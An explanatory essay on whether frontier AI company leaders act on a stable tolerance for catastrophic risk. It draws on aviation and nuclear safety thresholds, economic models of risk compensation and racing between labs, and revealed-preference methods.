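# Evidence on whether frontier AI leaders act on a stable acceptable level of catastrophic risk

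## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Leaders at most of these companies have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and the companies have kept building it. This raises the question of how much risk the leaders are prepared to accept, and whether that amount stays the same from one decision to the next.

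The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Its signatories declared that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list of notable signatories, but Elon Musk is not. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed when the statement came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

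The signatories gave no probability and did not promise to slow down, so a person could have signed while believing the danger to be one in a thousand, or one in three. A chief executive could also sign and carry on without contradiction if they expected the benefits to outweigh the danger, or expected a rival to do the same work less carefully. The amount of risk remains puzzling. This puzzle reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, and observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

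"The company" is also an imprecise term for whoever accepts the risk. A chief executive, a board and a company as a whole may tolerate quite different levels of risk. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), joined its board in September 2026. Axios reported that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. There is no reason to assume that Altman or the other directors would accept the same level of risk as Christiano. At Anthropic, the board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's published risk assessment when the case for proceeding rests partly on what other developers are doing, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, while Meta and xAI each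 have a founder in charge, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk respectively. A company's actions may therefore be a compromise that matches no single person's tolerance.

### Risk tolerance, and which risk it applies to

Catastrophic risk means the probability of very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction. People who quote numbers for it often mean different events and dates, so a number is hard to interpret without its author's definition.

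Risk tolerance is the highest level of catastrophic risk that a decision-maker will accept and still go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold, which has two components, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Its example is a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. Any company that releases a system accepts some such level of risk, whether or not anyone there has written it down.

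A tolerance can apply to several quantities. Engineers in older industries distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most mature safety-critical industries use these two concepts to judge a system against criteria fixed in advance. AI developers increasingly talk instead about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds by going ahead, which they need a baseline to measure. For the question of whether to build at all, the baseline is the catastrophic risk that would remain if that developer stopped and the others went on.

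Two chief executives with firm limits on catastrophic risk can reach opposite decisions if one limits total risk and the other limits the risk their own company adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if one company closed tomorrow and its rivals continued, and 11% if it stayed in business. The company's marginal risk is then one percentage point. A chief executive who refuses to take part in anything with a total risk above 5% would have to close the company, even though closing it removes only that one point. One who refuses to add more than two percentage points could keep it open.

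One weakness of a limit on marginal risk is that the baseline can move. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Other fields also judge risk by comparison. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But if five AI developers each add one point of risk and each measures itself against the other four, the total rises by five points without anyone breaking a limit. They can then do it again from the higher baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

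### Acceptable risk in aviation and nuclear power

Planes and reactors make a useful comparison because their regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk.

To certify a large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any "catastrophic" failure condition in the aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the plane. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A plane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

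The number comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours. Checking every possible failure against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept these values ever since because it judges that the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable.

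To show compliance, the manufacturer identifies the ways its systems could fail, analyses how likely each failure is, and supports the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. The FAA then decides whether the design complies. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also does not treat that figure as a target for the accident rate.

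The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a different unit, core damage frequency, which is the yearly probability that a reactor has an accident that damages its core. NRC staff papers (1997) give the value as one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors exactly at that level would have one such accident a century on average. The figure is a "subsidiary objective", a more convenient stand-in for the commission's underlying objectives about harm to public health.

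The number has limited legal force. The NRC instructed its staff to write that, under commission policy, safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Earlier instructions told staff to use the goals when the NRC developed or revised regulations, not to decide individual licences. By 1997, however, the staff were proposing guidelines for decisions about particular plants that drew on the same figure. Under NRC rules, the holder of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must maintain a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways the plant could fail and how likely each one is, and must upgrade it every four years until the plant shuts permanently. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a new licensing route, opened that year, in which applicants must demonstrate an appropriate level of safety with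 risk metrics that the NRC accepts. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

None of these figures converts directly into a tolerance for AI catastrophe. They are rates for events that could recur, and regulators can correct them using decades of operating experience, whereas extinction would happen only once. The regulatory arrangement does carry over. A public authority sets the level, the company has to show that its design meets it, and the level stays fixed while designs change to meet it. It also seems wrong to say that an AI leader has a stable tolerance only if they state an exact number and apply it mechanically, since the FAA and the NRC don't treat their own numbers that way.

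### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

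Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards or halt. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon unless it has filters on dangerous requests, controls on who has access, and better protection against theft. Its staff test each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the safeguards must be in place before the company goes further.

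A capability threshold is a rough proxy for a risk tolerance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities, for the good reason that testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues accepted this and recommended that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would take it past that point, and rely mainly on those capabilities in its day-to-day decisions.

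Without that first step, outsiders can't tell from a capability threshold how much risk a company tolerates. The danger from a model that can help with a biological weapon also depends on how many people want one and how good the defences are, and Ziosi and colleagues complain that capability thresholds often neglect such outside factors. So two companies with identical thresholds could be accepting very different risks, and one company could accept more risk this year than last without changing its policy. Core damage frequency is also a stand-in for harm, but it is a probability, and nuclear engineers can relate it to harm. That connection is mostly missing for AI, so outsiders have to infer a company's tolerance from its conduct.

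### Three readings of the same conduct

One possibility is that the leaders have a **risk target**, meaning a stable risk tolerance that governs their choices, so that they adjust capability to keep risk near it. They would hold back after alarming test results and push on after a breakthrough in safety. A leader who accepts a 1% risk in January but a 15% risk in June, because a competitor has caught up, has a tolerance each time but not a stable one, and so has no risk target.

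A developer may instead have a **capability target**, a level of capability, often with a date attached, that it pursues whatever the risk turns out to be. Such a developer may care a good deal about safety and spend heavily on it. It can be identified by how it responds to bad news about risk, when it may work harder on safeguards but keeps the same target.

Or leaders may have **no coherent target**, meaning that their choices fit neither a stable level of risk nor a stable capability goal. Their choices would instead depend on rivals, incidents, money or internal politics. A company might stop a project after an embarrassing accident, then cut short its testing three months later because of a competitor's new release, and each decision could seem sensible to the people making it.

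The difference between a capability target and a risk target has practical consequences, most obviously for safety research. Suppose a developer plans a model that carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and researchers find a technique that halves the risk. If the developer has a capability target, it builds the planned model and the risk falls to 2%. If it has a risk target of 4%, it builds a more capable model that brings the risk back to 4%, so the research speeds up development without making the world safer.

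Economists use the term risk compensation for taking back some or all of a safety gain by behaving more dangerously. In 1975, Sam Peltzman made the classic claim that motorists largely cancelled out the safety improvements to cars of the period by driving more dangerously. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* (2024) apply the idea to an AI lab, using a simple formal model in which safety work acts as a cut in the "price of capabilities". How much of the safety gain the lab takes back depends on how much danger was already restraining it. If fear of catastrophe is holding the lab well below the capability it would otherwise choose, it may take back the whole gain or more. If it is already building as much as it would in a perfectly safe world, it has nothing to take back, and safety work improves the odds of survival. Trammell guessed in 2024 that safety concerns were not yet restraining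 developers much, but had a good chance of doing so later, once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether warning the leaders would work. Better evidence of danger should slow a developer with a risk target, provided the developer believes it. A developer with a capability target might redirect some of its safety budget in response to the same evidence but would not change its target, and a legal cap on capability would have more effect. If the leaders are mostly following one another, a warning to any one of them may achieve very little unless its rivals act on it too.

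## Theoretical models of how a developer chooses its level of risk

Economists have studied risk compensation since the 1970s, at first in drivers and more recently in models of AI companies. The models predict effects of different sizes, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer wants and what its rivals will do.

### Drivers, cyclists and the risk thermostat

Peltzman based his 1975 claim about motorists on an evaluation of 29 safety standards, covering features such as seat belts, that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had issued in 1968. He treated safety as a good that drivers would exchange for "driving intensity" once their cars were safer than they expected. In his model, drivers want to drive fast, and a safer car makes the expected consequences of doing so less harmful. They do not aim at a particular level of danger.

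In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* describes it as a feedback loop that, like a thermostat, keeps people at a comfortable level of risk. If engineers make a road safer, drivers speed up until it feels as dangerous as before, and if the road gets worse, they slow down. *An Innovative Approach to Surveying the Geometry of Visibility Triangles* notes that, on this theory, accident losses persist until people change the level of risk they aim for. A developer with a risk target would likewise take more risks when safety improved and fewer when it worsened.

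In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people regulate the risk they perceive. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, which concerns the objective probability of harm, from homeostasis, a psychological tendency to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. An AI leader could therefore hold perceived risk at 5% for years while actual risk rose to 20%, if the company's tests failed to detect the increase.

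Evidence from everyday life mostly suggests that people offset only part of the protection a safety measure gives. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the use of risk compensation in HIV prevention, says that later work showed Peltzman's results to be wrong. The face-mask study found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this cancelled at most part of the protection. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries from bicycle helmets probably outweighs any change in behaviour. Results vary considerably between individual studies. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another in which men rode faster with a helmet and women did not, and a third in which motorcyclists tended to compensate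 for their helmets by speeding. Wilde's theory predicts that people restore all of the risk that a safety measure removes, so these findings count against it as a general account of behaviour.

Studies of cyclists are weaker evidence about AI companies because most cyclists have little to gain by going slightly faster. Philip Trammell points out that the evidence for large offsets, where riskier behavior cancels much of the benefit of a safety measure, is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. There, a little more speed can noticeably raise a driver's chance of winning. A company competing to build the most capable AI is more like these drivers because it is also trying to beat rivals.

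### Trammell's model of a single lab

Competition isn't necessary for a large offset, however. Trammell's notes on risk compensation show this with one lab and no rivals.

People outside the lab first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab sees the result and chooses C, the capability of the system it deploys. Trammell assumes that the lab does no safety work of its own, to exclude a separate effect in which the lab responds to outside safety work by cutting its own. P is the probability that the deployed system proves safe rather than causing an existential catastrophe. P equals 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises, and rises with S.

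The lab's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k if everyone survives, where k is how much the lab prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe. The lab chooses C to maximise its expected payoff, P × (C + k).

In the main version of the model, P = e^(−C/S). A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S. The lab stops where these are equal, at C = S − k. Survival then has probability e^(k/S − 1), and the effect of more safety work depends on k:

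- **Full offset.** If k is zero, the lab considers life without AI as bad as extinction. It raises C in proportion to S, and the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does.
- **More than full offset.** If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case, safety work backfires. With k = 1, the lab builds nothing until S exceeds 1, so everyone survives. When S reaches 2 it builds a system with C = 1, and survival falls to 61%. At S = 4 it is down to 47%.
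- **Partial offset.** If k is negative, the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. With k = −1, raising S from 1 to 4 lifts survival from 14% to 29%. It would have risen to 61% if the lab had left C alone.

The result changes if capability stops being useful above some limit. Suppose k = 1 again, but the lab gains nothing from raising C above 3. Once it reaches that limit, at S = 4, increases in capability no longer offset further safety work, and by S = 30 the chance of survival has recovered to 90%. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made flying worth the danger, while later ones mostly made each flight safer, because flying an airliner recklessly would gain passengers little more than a slightly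 earlier arrival.

Full offset can also occur when the curve is not exponential. Replying to a comment on his notes, Trammell considers a curve on which the first small steps in capability are almost harmless, again with k set to zero. If P = 1 − (C/S)², the lab maximises its payoff at C ≈ 0.58 × S, where P is 2/3 whatever the value of S, so the chance of catastrophe stays at one in three.

This lab's leaders maximise expected payoff, and the shape of the curve keeps their chosen risk at one in three. An observer who watched them for a decade might wrongly conclude that they had decided to tolerate that level of risk. With the same values, they would run a 63% risk on the exponential curve, whereas a leader with a risk target would keep to the same figure on both curves. The chosen risk also settles towards a constant when k is not zero, because k/S shrinks as safety work accumulates.

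The level of risk can also stay constant when a lab is mistaken about its safety. On the exponential curve with k = 0, a lab that thinks it has twice as much safety as it really has will choose a system twice as capable as it would if it knew the true amount. It believes it is running a 63% risk but is actually running an 86% risk, and neither figure changes as S grows.

Even if the probability of a catastrophe stays constant, the harm it would cause can grow. *AI Safety* (2024) compares an AI system to a rock climber who is certain to fall and whose chalk only lets her climb higher first. If a system is certain to fail eventually, a safety measure that delays the failure until the system is more powerful makes the outcome worse. The argument depends heavily on those assumptions, and it fails if safety work can prevent the failure altogether. In Trammell's model, a catastrophe is equally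 bad at every level of capability, so this effect does not arise.

### One breakthrough, four developers

A simpler formula makes the possible motives easier to compare. Let the probability of catastrophe be C/(100·S), so a system with C = 5 carries a 5% risk when S = 1. A research breakthrough then doubles S to 2.

If risk is C/200, where C is the system's capability, a developer with a 5% risk target builds a system with C = 10, and its risk is still 5%. A developer with a capability target of C = 5 builds the system it had planned, and its risk falls to 2.5%.

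A third developer matches its main rival's capability, and its leaders may have no view about the right level of capability or risk. If the rival has the risk target, the follower also moves to C = 10 and a 5% risk. If the rival has the capability target, the follower stays at C = 5 and its risk falls to 2.5%. If the rival jumps to C = 20 to impress investors, the follower's risk doubles to 10% despite the breakthrough.

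The payoff-maximiser with k = 0 would choose C = 50 before the breakthrough and C = 100 after it, with a 50% risk both times. Like the developer with a risk target, it doubles capability in response to the breakthrough, but it tolerates ten times the risk.

If the news is bad and S turns out to be 0.5 instead of 1, the planned system with C = 5 carries a 10% risk. A developer with a risk target cuts C to 2.5 to return to that target. A developer with a capability target keeps C at 5 and accepts the 10% risk, or perhaps funds more safety work first to reduce it.

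A leader might want to promise both a limit on risk and a development deadline, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a regulator can guarantee both. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced model would have about 57 times the permitted monthly hazard without protection, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and together they take about 17 of the 30 months allowed for all development. If safety research proves half as productive as expected, the halvings alone take about 34 months, and the regulator must give up either the limit or the deadline. The date slips if the regulator caps the hazard, whereas rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power keep to the schedule but let the risk vary. The scenario relies on another group's judgements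 because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

### Why competition can use up a safety gain

Most models of AI development include at least two companies. An early one, by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, describes development as a race in which precautions slow companies down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each company in such a race can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

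In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled how a safety breakthrough affects such a race. Modeling Cooperation, which built a web app of the model with Trager, explains it with a curve that plots the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could become safer without losing performance. But if its rivals use the breakthrough to improve performance instead, the safer company falls behind. All the companies may end up with more capable systems that are as risky as their old ones.

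The exception is a company already at the performance boundary, where going further would be too expensive. Safety improvements at such a company always reduce risk, as they do for Trammell's lab at its upper limit. Oddly, this implies that safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety. When companies are holding back somewhat, only large improvements are sure to reduce risk.

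Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how likely safety work is to raise total risk. Trammell expects that it typically will when a lab prefers life without AI to catastrophe and danger keeps the lab far below its preferred capability. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the competitive model, the result requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Trammell's main curve also assumes that safety work scales to every level of capability. A technique that secures today's chatbots but does little for far more capable systems would give a lab much less reason to push ahead, so the dispute depends largely on how well safety methods carry over to later models. Trammell advises people to look for work that makes moderately capable systems safer without also making safer the systems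 that labs are holding back for fear of catastrophe.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tradeoff into equations. Companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and a disaster hurts them all. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

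where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its performance, A is a constant, and α measures how well safety improves with computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance itself grows with computing power to the power β. If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Among identical companies, cheaper computing therefore makes disaster less likely when α is greater than θβ, and more likely when it is smaller. As Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, there is much less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

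Their results also imply that subsidising the most cautious company can increase the total risk. This often happens when the company is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors. The subsidy usually reduces the total risk if the company believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors think.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though they expect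 that winning would, on average, be bad for the winner itself.

Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −500, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −20 on average (80 − 100). Losing to a rival is worth −100, because the company faces the same 20% risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Everyone would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth zero, so a company with no rivals would stop. But a company that is sure someone will build it would rather win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* and adds that companies may as well take part and hope to win.

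In this model, the amount of risk a company accepts depends on the number of competitors as well as its leaders' values. The same leaders would accept less risk in an industry of two companies than in an industry of ten, so outsiders could mistake their response to a new competitor for a change in their values. The model could also explain why executives who are racing might sincerely ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them.

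*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using methods from investment theory. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition pushes companies to deploy as fast as possible even though their projected returns are negative. This contradicts the intuition from nuclear deterrence that everyone will hold back if the shared catastrophe is terrible enough.

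### When rivals slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint because the two companies in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk unless the most capable AI gets ahead of safety, in which case a disaster can strike at any moment and end both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

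The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing course. Between the two values, either racing or a slower pace can persist. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

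In one example the hazard is 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If its rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. If the rival would instead also slow down after catching up, the leader slows down and both stay out of danger. With the same values and the same size of threat, the two cases differ only in what the companies expect of each other.

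Two companies that pace in this model care only about profit, yet they keep capability exactly level with safety, as a developer with a risk target of zero would. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because it lets a careful company grow nearly as fast as a reckless one. A safety gain therefore encourages restraint here, whereas in the safety-performance model it may encourage recklessness. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range of danger, because a company that can develop an AI model internally for long enough before its rival sees it has more to gain from breaking away.

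Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three labs, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs could jointly set a common pace, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

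Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs had kept to their old pace, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%, which offsets about 26% of the safety gain. With two larger improvements, the offset is roughly 29% and 34%, closer to the partial offsets in road safety than to Trammell's full one. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

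In Gan's baseline, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. After a smaller cut, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what each lab keeps if it doesn't win. The Chicago economists are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down in response to a company that can credibly commit to caution.

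### Developers with a limited budget for safety

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems, uses a less mathematical model that gives more weight to company politics. In its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Outsiders can improve safety with techniques that provide more of it for the same sacrifice, or by persuading the developer to sacrifice more, which Redwood calls increasing its safety budget.

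This could describe two quite different developers. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but has to move quickly, perhaps because it has a rival a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. Such a developer may spend more on safety as its lead grows. Under "limited political will", the developer worries less about catastrophe than the advocate does, but makes concessions as long as they aren't too burdensome, for example to keep valuable employees who might otherwise quit.

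A developer making such concessions accepts a fixed cost. Better techniques reduce its risk, as they do for a developer with a capability target, because the same budget buys more protection. Alarming evidence makes no difference unless someone increases the budget in response.

Redwood Research also says the model fails when a company is under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company will then choose the measures that satisfy those people at the lowest cost, and these may do little for safety. Redwood expects both this situation and simple bargaining to occur, and considers this one plausibly more important. The company would then have no coherent target level of risk, and its precautions would depend on who was pressing it most effectively at the time.

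### Predictions for the three readings

How a developer with a risk target responds to a rival depends on whether the target covers total risk or only the risk the developer adds. A rival's advance raises total risk, so a developer limiting the total should slow down to compensate, and should speed up if the rival pauses. A developer limiting only the risk it adds may do the reverse, because releasing a powerful system adds less danger when a competitor already has one. It could then look much like a developer that just follows its rivals. In the table, a capability target means an absolute level, so a company that aims to stay ahead of everyone else belongs in the last column.

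| Event | Risk target | Capability target | No coherent target (here, following rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety gain | Builds a more capable system, and risk returns to the target | Builds the planned system, and risk falls | Speeds up only if rivals do |
| Bad news about risk | Slows down or adds safeguards until risk is back at the target | May add safeguards, but keeps the planned capability and date | Changes little unless rivals react or outside pressure grows |
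| A rival's advance | Slows down if limiting total risk; may speed up if limiting marginal risk | Keeps to its plan | Speeds up to match |
| A rival's pause | May speed up if limiting total risk; may slow down if limiting marginal risk | Keeps to its plan | Slows down too |

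## What a developer's behaviour can and cannot reveal about its risk tolerance

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. If this method worked for AI companies, an outsider could infer a developer's risk tolerance from its launches and pauses, without relying on what its chief executive says in interviews.

### How economists infer values from choices

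Paul Samuelson began developing the revealed-preference approach in 1938 because he wanted economics to do without subjective preferences, which nobody can observe. Hausman (2023) sets out the idea in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. A person who picks one option when she could have had another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Her choices are consistent if she never picks only the second on another occasion when both are available. If her choices are consistent, an observer can rank all the options from those choices alone.

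Hausman objects that such a ranking need not match her preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If choices defined preferences, he would have preferred death to eloping. Economists can therefore infer preferences from choices only if they assume something about beliefs, and they can infer beliefs only if they assume something about preferences. Similarly, a chief executive who launched a catastrophic system after wrongly judging it safe would not have shown a preference for catastrophe.

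The best-known attempts to measure risk tolerance this way use wages. Suppose employers have to pay each lumberjack an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them annually. A thousand lumberjacks then receive a total of $1 million for one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The New York Times used this example in January 2026, and the statistician Andrew Gelman attacked it in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026). Actual studies compare the pay of many workers and use regression to separate the effect of danger from those of age, education and experience. Governments use such values to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value at $14.2 million.

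In *Risk without reward*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, the economists Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden reject the method. The method assumes that workers know the risks, although employers have a reason to hide them. It gives each worker the average accident rate of a large group and ignores fatal diseases, which are far more common than fatal accidents. Studies that use it also tend to find more compensation for risk for white, unionised and better-paid workers than for Black, non-union and lower-paid ones, which suggests that they partly measure bargaining power.

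Selective publication adds to the problem. *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, 2012) found that correcting for it cuts the average wage-based estimate of the value of a statistical life by 70–80%. Even Viscusi, whom Dorman and Boden call the method's chief advocate, finds statistically significant publication bias. Some readers of Gelman's post replied that newer and better-designed studies do find extra pay for dangerous work. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) is more guarded, and reports that better data removed some biases but revealed others.

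An AI executive is better informed and has far more bargaining power than most lumberjacks, so some of these objections are weaker here. But unlike a lumberjack, who accepts a risk to himself, an AI executive accepts one on behalf of everybody. *Valuing Risk Reductions* quotes a 2008 US Senate bill that called it "questionable" to apply values based on voluntary risks to involuntary ones. The danger executives would accept for themselves is therefore a poor guide to how much they would impose on others, which could be more or less.

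Speed limits are a closer parallel, because legislators, like AI developers, choose a risk for other people. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 did so immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, treat each increase as a decision to trade lives for time. In a fuller study, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, they estimate that 21 states that raised the limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel per life lost. At average wages, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

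The states accepted this exchange, so on average they valued a life at no more than $1.54 million, and possibly much less. This holds only if legislators understood the exchange and voted roughly as a typical driver would have wished. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible, partly because the National Research Council had published a widely circulated report three years earlier on the effects of higher speeds.

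### A rule for going ahead

A launch gives similarly one-sided information about an AI developer. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the developer goes ahead, and q the probability if it stops, which is the baseline risk. Let b be the extra risk it would accept for the sake of the benefits. The developer goes ahead if

p ≤ q + b

An outsider who sees a launch and assumes the developer follows this rule can infer only that b is at least p − q.

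Suppose the developer believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it goes ahead and 24% if it doesn't, because it expects its rivals to build much the same thing. Going ahead shows that it will tolerate at least one percentage point of added risk. If it instead believes that the chance would be only 5% without it, because nobody else is close, going ahead shows that it will tolerate at least 20 points. Its observed behaviour is the same in both cases, and in both its chief executive could truthfully tell a reporter that the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

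If the developer believes q is 30% because its rivals are more careless, launching doesn't show that it tolerates added risk, since even a developer with b = 0 would go ahead. Whether that belief would justify building the system is a separate question.

The size of b depends on what the developer expects to gain. Suppose it values a catastrophe at 0, survival without its system at 1, and survival with its system at 1 + g. To maximise expected value, it should go ahead when (1 − p)(1 + g) is at least 1 − q. Rearranging gives p ≤ q + g(1 − p), so b equals g(1 − p). If p is 25%, going ahead is justified when the system makes survival at least about 1.3% more valuable if q is 24%, or about 27% more valuable if q is 5%.

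A large g could come from money, fame or idealism. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that a few scientists and chief executives have called creating AI a moral imperative. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept a large risk for much the same reason that a patient agrees to dangerous surgery, but the executive also imposes that risk on people who haven't consented to it.

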